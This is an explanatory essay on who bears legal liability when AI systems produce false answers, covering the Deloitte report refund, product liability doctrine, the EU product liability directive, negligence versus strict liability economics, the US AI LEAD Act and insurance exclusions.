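### Deloitte's final instalment

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte under a written contract to review the computer system used to automate penalties for people on welfare. According to CFO Dive, the contract was worth about A$440,000.

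Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) include a welfare academic's list of errors in the report, which a journalist sent to the department in August. The report cited two works attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists, and an article attributed to Carolyn Adams that apparently doesn't exist either. Paoli (2025) reported that it also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Its citation for the federal court case *Amato* belonged to an unrelated migration case.

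The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyze computer code. Deloitte later told Australia's finance department that it had also used AI to summarize a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Tania Rishniw, a senior official at the employment department, objected that the firm had apologized to her department without mentioning AI as the cause. Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI.

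Rishniw demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract price, and Deloitte did. She argued that the instalment depended on the report meeting professional standards. On that view, the department didn't have to prove a loss or show that Deloitte had been careless, and the software's error rate was irrelevant.

Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations had not changed. That is possible if someone added the citations after finishing the analysis. But the department had asked for advice "underpinned by clear evidence", and readers can't check a finding against a book that doesn't exist. Deloitte's disclosure was also incomplete. In its letter about the revised report, Deloitte wrote that the methodology sections now recorded the AI use the department had agreed to, but it did not mention the use that had gone wrong.

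The refund was a private settlement between Deloitte and a client with enough influence to insist on it. The people whose benefits depend on the system had no contract with Deloitte and no instalment to reclaim. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that another Deloitte report, written for a Canadian government, appeared to contain fabricated research. No refund had been announced.

### Products that nobody can make safe

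Air Canada and Deloitte both answered for software they had chosen to use. Product liability could let an injured person sue the developer, even if that person had bought nothing from it.

The classic American statement of the rule is section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1965 and many courts adopted. It makes sellers strictly liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user. Comment k, an official note to the section, covers products that cannot be made safe "in the present state of human knowledge". Its main example is the Pasteur rabies vaccine, which could cause serious harm but protected people from a disease that is almost always fatal. Such a product is not defective if the manufacturer prepares it properly and supplies proper directions and a warning.

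A developer could describe confabulation in the same terms. Under Das and Srivastava's assumptions, a model's useful ability to produce new statements comes with a tendency to produce some false ones. The developer could add that it warns every user.

The comparison has limits because comment k protects a product whose danger remains after the manufacturer has made it as safe as its purpose allows. On the Artificial Analysis benchmark, one leading model gave about five times as many wrong answers as another, and a developer can add searches and filters to any model. To claim that protection, the developer would therefore have to show that a safer design would not have prevented the error. Even for medicines, courts differ on how closely to examine whether a safer design was possible. California's supreme court extended comment k's protection to all prescription drugs in *Brown v. Superior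 Court* (1988), while courts in some other states ask whether the particular drug had a safer alternative.

Comment k also assumes that the warning reaches the person at risk, or at least their doctor. A patient who accepts a vaccine gets both its benefit and its risk. Ashley MacIsaac got no benefit from the Google summary that called him a sex offender, and no warning could have helped him avoid it. The vaccine comparison works better for a user who follows a chatbot's medical advice, although a notice that answers may be wrong is much vaguer than a leaflet listing known side effects.

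Vaccine law also shows that a legislature can limit a manufacturer's liability and still compensate the injured. In 1986 Congress restricted lawsuits over unavoidable side effects and set up a compensation program, funded by a tax on each dose, that does not require proof of fault. A similar fund for AI errors would be harder to run. Officials can list the recognized injuries from a vaccine, but they would have to investigate each claim that a false answer had caused someone to lose a job.

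An American court must decide whether a chatbot is a product before it can apply product liability law. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes twelve coordinated California cases in which OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service". In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, another court treated a chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. These disputes are about psychological harm rather than invented facts.

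A closer case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart much like a compass. A chatbot that identifies a mushroom gives its user words, as the encyclopedia did, but it produces them in response to that user's description or photograph, which makes it more like an instrument.

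### The European defense for undiscoverable defects

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles part of this question by defining software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover older ones. An update that substantially changes an older chatbot could bring it under the new rules.

Liability does not depend on fault. It falls mainly on the manufacturer, which includes a company that puts its name on someone else's product and presents itself as the maker. An airline that offered a chatbot as its own could therefore be liable along with the developer.

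Manufacturers have a defense if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The introduction to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company itself knew. A developer can't use this defense for a known minimum error rate, because any published proof it cites that its model must make errors also shows that the tendency was discoverable.

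The developer might reply that nobody could have discovered this particular error in advance. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in 1995, under the old directive, after a reusable mineral-water bottle burst and injured a child. The manufacturer argued that no available inspection could reliably have found the crack. The court held that the defense covers only unknown dangers, so it does not apply when a manufacturer knows of a danger but cannot detect it in a single bottle. A false answer that gets past a developer's filters resembles that bottle. One difference makes the defense even harder for the developer to use: the bottle was a faulty specimen, whereas every copy of a model has the tendency to confabulate.

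The error floor could still help a developer at an earlier stage, when the injured person must prove that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. The developer can argue that nobody is entitled to expect a chatbot that never errs, and the existence of a better model does not by itself prove that the developer's model was defective.

However, the directive's introduction states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behavior should remain liable when that behavior causes harm. Courts use such passages to interpret the rules, but the passages are not binding. Courts will probably expect more of a chatbot when it answers a question about a medicine's dose than when it guesses a birthday.

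The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Someone in Walters's position, with no expert and no access to the developer's records, would benefit from both rules. Terms of service cannot exclude this liability, but a court may reduce compensation for people whose own carelessness contributed to their injury.

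In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled on a column in an Austrian newspaper that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The EU's new product liability directive also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book.

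If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer would argue that the answer was information rather than a product, and the injured person would argue that the defective product was the software that composed it. The second argument seems better, because the directive is meant to cover damage that software causes "through its execution", and a chatbot's answer exists only because the software ran. But the distinction between the answer and the software is slight, and it could decide whether the directive covers confabulation.

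### Harms that the directive leaves out

Even if a false answer counts as a product defect, the directive compensates only individuals, and only for a fixed list of kinds of damage, which does not include damage to reputation. According to the introduction, harms such as purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not create liability by themselves.

| Example of harm from an AI error | Does the directive cover it? |
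|---|---|
| Injury from false medical advice | Yes, if the software counts as a defective product |
| Family photographs deleted by an AI assistant | Yes, on the same condition |
| Business records deleted in the same way | No |
| A full fare paid because of wrong advice | No, the loss is purely financial |
| A concert canceled because of a false accusation | No |
| Medically recognized depression after a false accusation | Possibly, as psychological injury |

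The directive would therefore not have helped Moffatt, MacIsaac, Wolf River or the Australian department. They would have had to rely on other national law, which the directive leaves in place.

The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would still have required fault, but it would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. National rules on fault therefore still govern most claims over damaged reputations and lost money.

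### Twenty cents an answer

The choice between negligence and strict liability determines who bears the loss when an AI makes an error that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Suppose a model gives a million answers and ten of them contain such an error, each causing $20,000 of harm. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing and the ten people harmed lose $200,000 between them. Under strict liability, the developer pays the $200,000 and can spread it across all users by adding 20 cents to the price of each answer.

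Strict liability would not necessarily make the developer more careful. Suppose a $50,000 filter could prevent four of the ten harms, which would otherwise cause $80,000 in losses. A strictly liable developer would install it to save money. A developer under a negligence rule would install it too, because a court with these figures would consider it careless not to. If the filter cost $150,000, the developer would not install it under either rule.

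The economist Steven Shavell identified a different advantage of strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). When courts apply negligence to a car accident, they ask how carefully the driver drove, but seldom whether the trip was necessary. Careful drivers therefore have no legal reason to drive less, although every additional mile adds some risk. Under strict liability, they must pay for the accidents they cause even when they are careful, so they have a reason to skip trips that aren't worth the risk.

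The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to put an AI answer above every search result. Suppose an answer is worth 5 cents more to users than it costs to produce, but causes 20 cents of harm on average. Under a negligence rule, a careful company would provide the answer, leaving society 15 cents worse off each time. A strictly liable company would have to pay for the harm, so it would show only the links.

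An average can also obscure which answers are risky. If all ten harms came from 10,000 answers about whether named people had criminal records, the expected harm would be $20 for each of those answers and nothing for the other 990,000. Strict liability would then give the developer a strong reason to have the model abstain or require a source when asked about criminal records, but no reason to stop it from answering questions about recipes.

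Shavell also considered what victims can do to protect themselves. If developers paid for every loss, users would have less reason to check answers. Strict liability therefore suits people like MacIsaac, who could do nothing to protect themselves, better than it suits lawyers, who can open the cases they cite. Reducing compensation for careless users, as the EU directive allows, partly solves this problem.

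### True answers that developers would withhold

Strict liability could also suppress useful information. Suppose a true answer about a builder's fraud conviction is worth $30 to a homeowner but earns the AI developer only 2 cents. If the expected liability for answers of this type is $20 each, the developer will refuse to give them, although they do more good than harm, because it would pay for all of the harm and receive almost none of the benefit. This is an economic argument for the constitutional rule that defamation requires fault. It applies less to Air Canada, which sold tickets to customers who relied on its chatbot's advice.

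Developers might also withdraw whole services. Twenty cents is a lot to add to an answer that users get free, and small companies could find it harder to pay than Google would. But the figure depends on the assumed rate of harm. With one $20,000 harm in every 100 million answers, the extra cost would be 0.02 cents per answer. Published error rates don't show which figure is closer, because most wrong answers hurt nobody.

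The calculation also leaves out the cost of lawsuits. If legal expenses equaled the compensation, the charge would double to 40 cents and victims would receive half of it. For a loss the size of Moffatt's, an inexpensive tribunal may matter more than the choice between negligence and strict liability.

### Liability bills in Congress

The main American proposal, the *AI LEAD Act*, covers the harms that the European directive omits. Its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury". Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on September 29, 2025.

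The bill would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express promises about a product. They would also be strictly liable for harm from an AI system in "a defective condition unreasonably dangerous", even if they had taken "all possible care". The wording comes from section 402A, so a developer could argue that comment k's exception comes with it, even though strict liability seems to answer the argument from unavoidable error.

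The bill would usually require a claimant alleging careless design to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, but it does not clearly apply that requirement to strict liability. If courts applied it there too, a developer would escape liability for an error that no better design could have reduced. If they didn't, they would need another way to decide when a model that sometimes errs is defective. The constitutional limits on defamation suits would still apply to claims for damage to reputation, regardless of the bill.

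The bill is more lenient toward deployers than Rivers was toward Air Canada. A deployer would be liable in its own right only if it substantially modified the AI system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, if the developer was a party to the case and able to pay, a court would have to release the deployer on request. This protects a small shop that buys a chatbot it cannot inspect. The rule makes less sense for an airline, which knows its own fare rules and is better placed than the developer to test answers about them. The bill also lets individuals and attorneys general sue, but apparently not companies, so Wolf River could not use it on its own behalf.

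The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page lists it only as introduced. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both houses pass it first.

Other proposals are less developed. In September 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that negotiators were discussing a duty on companies to design safe AI products. The following month, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) described Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Democrats won both houses in November and are planning AI legislation for January, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer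 Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that this legislation may clarify when AI companies are liable for harm, but does not identify a particular bill.

### What insurers will cover

Companies that face liability for AI errors will want insurance, but some insurers have begun to exclude these risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and a category of claims that includes defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for several types of policy, including professional liability.

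A steady rate of unavoidable errors should not be hard to insure against. If a million answers cause ten harms on average and the harms are independent, there will be between 4 and 16 harms about 96% of the time. At $20,000 each, an insurer can expect to pay between $80,000 and $320,000 and set its price to match. The greater danger is a fault that affects everyone at once. If hundreds of companies use the same model and an update makes it misstate refund rights, they may all file claims in the same month.

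In 2025 Armilla launched an insurance policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. According to Armilla, the policy could pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The original 5% error rate counts as expected performance, so the business that uses the chatbot, or its customers, would still bear the cost of those errors.
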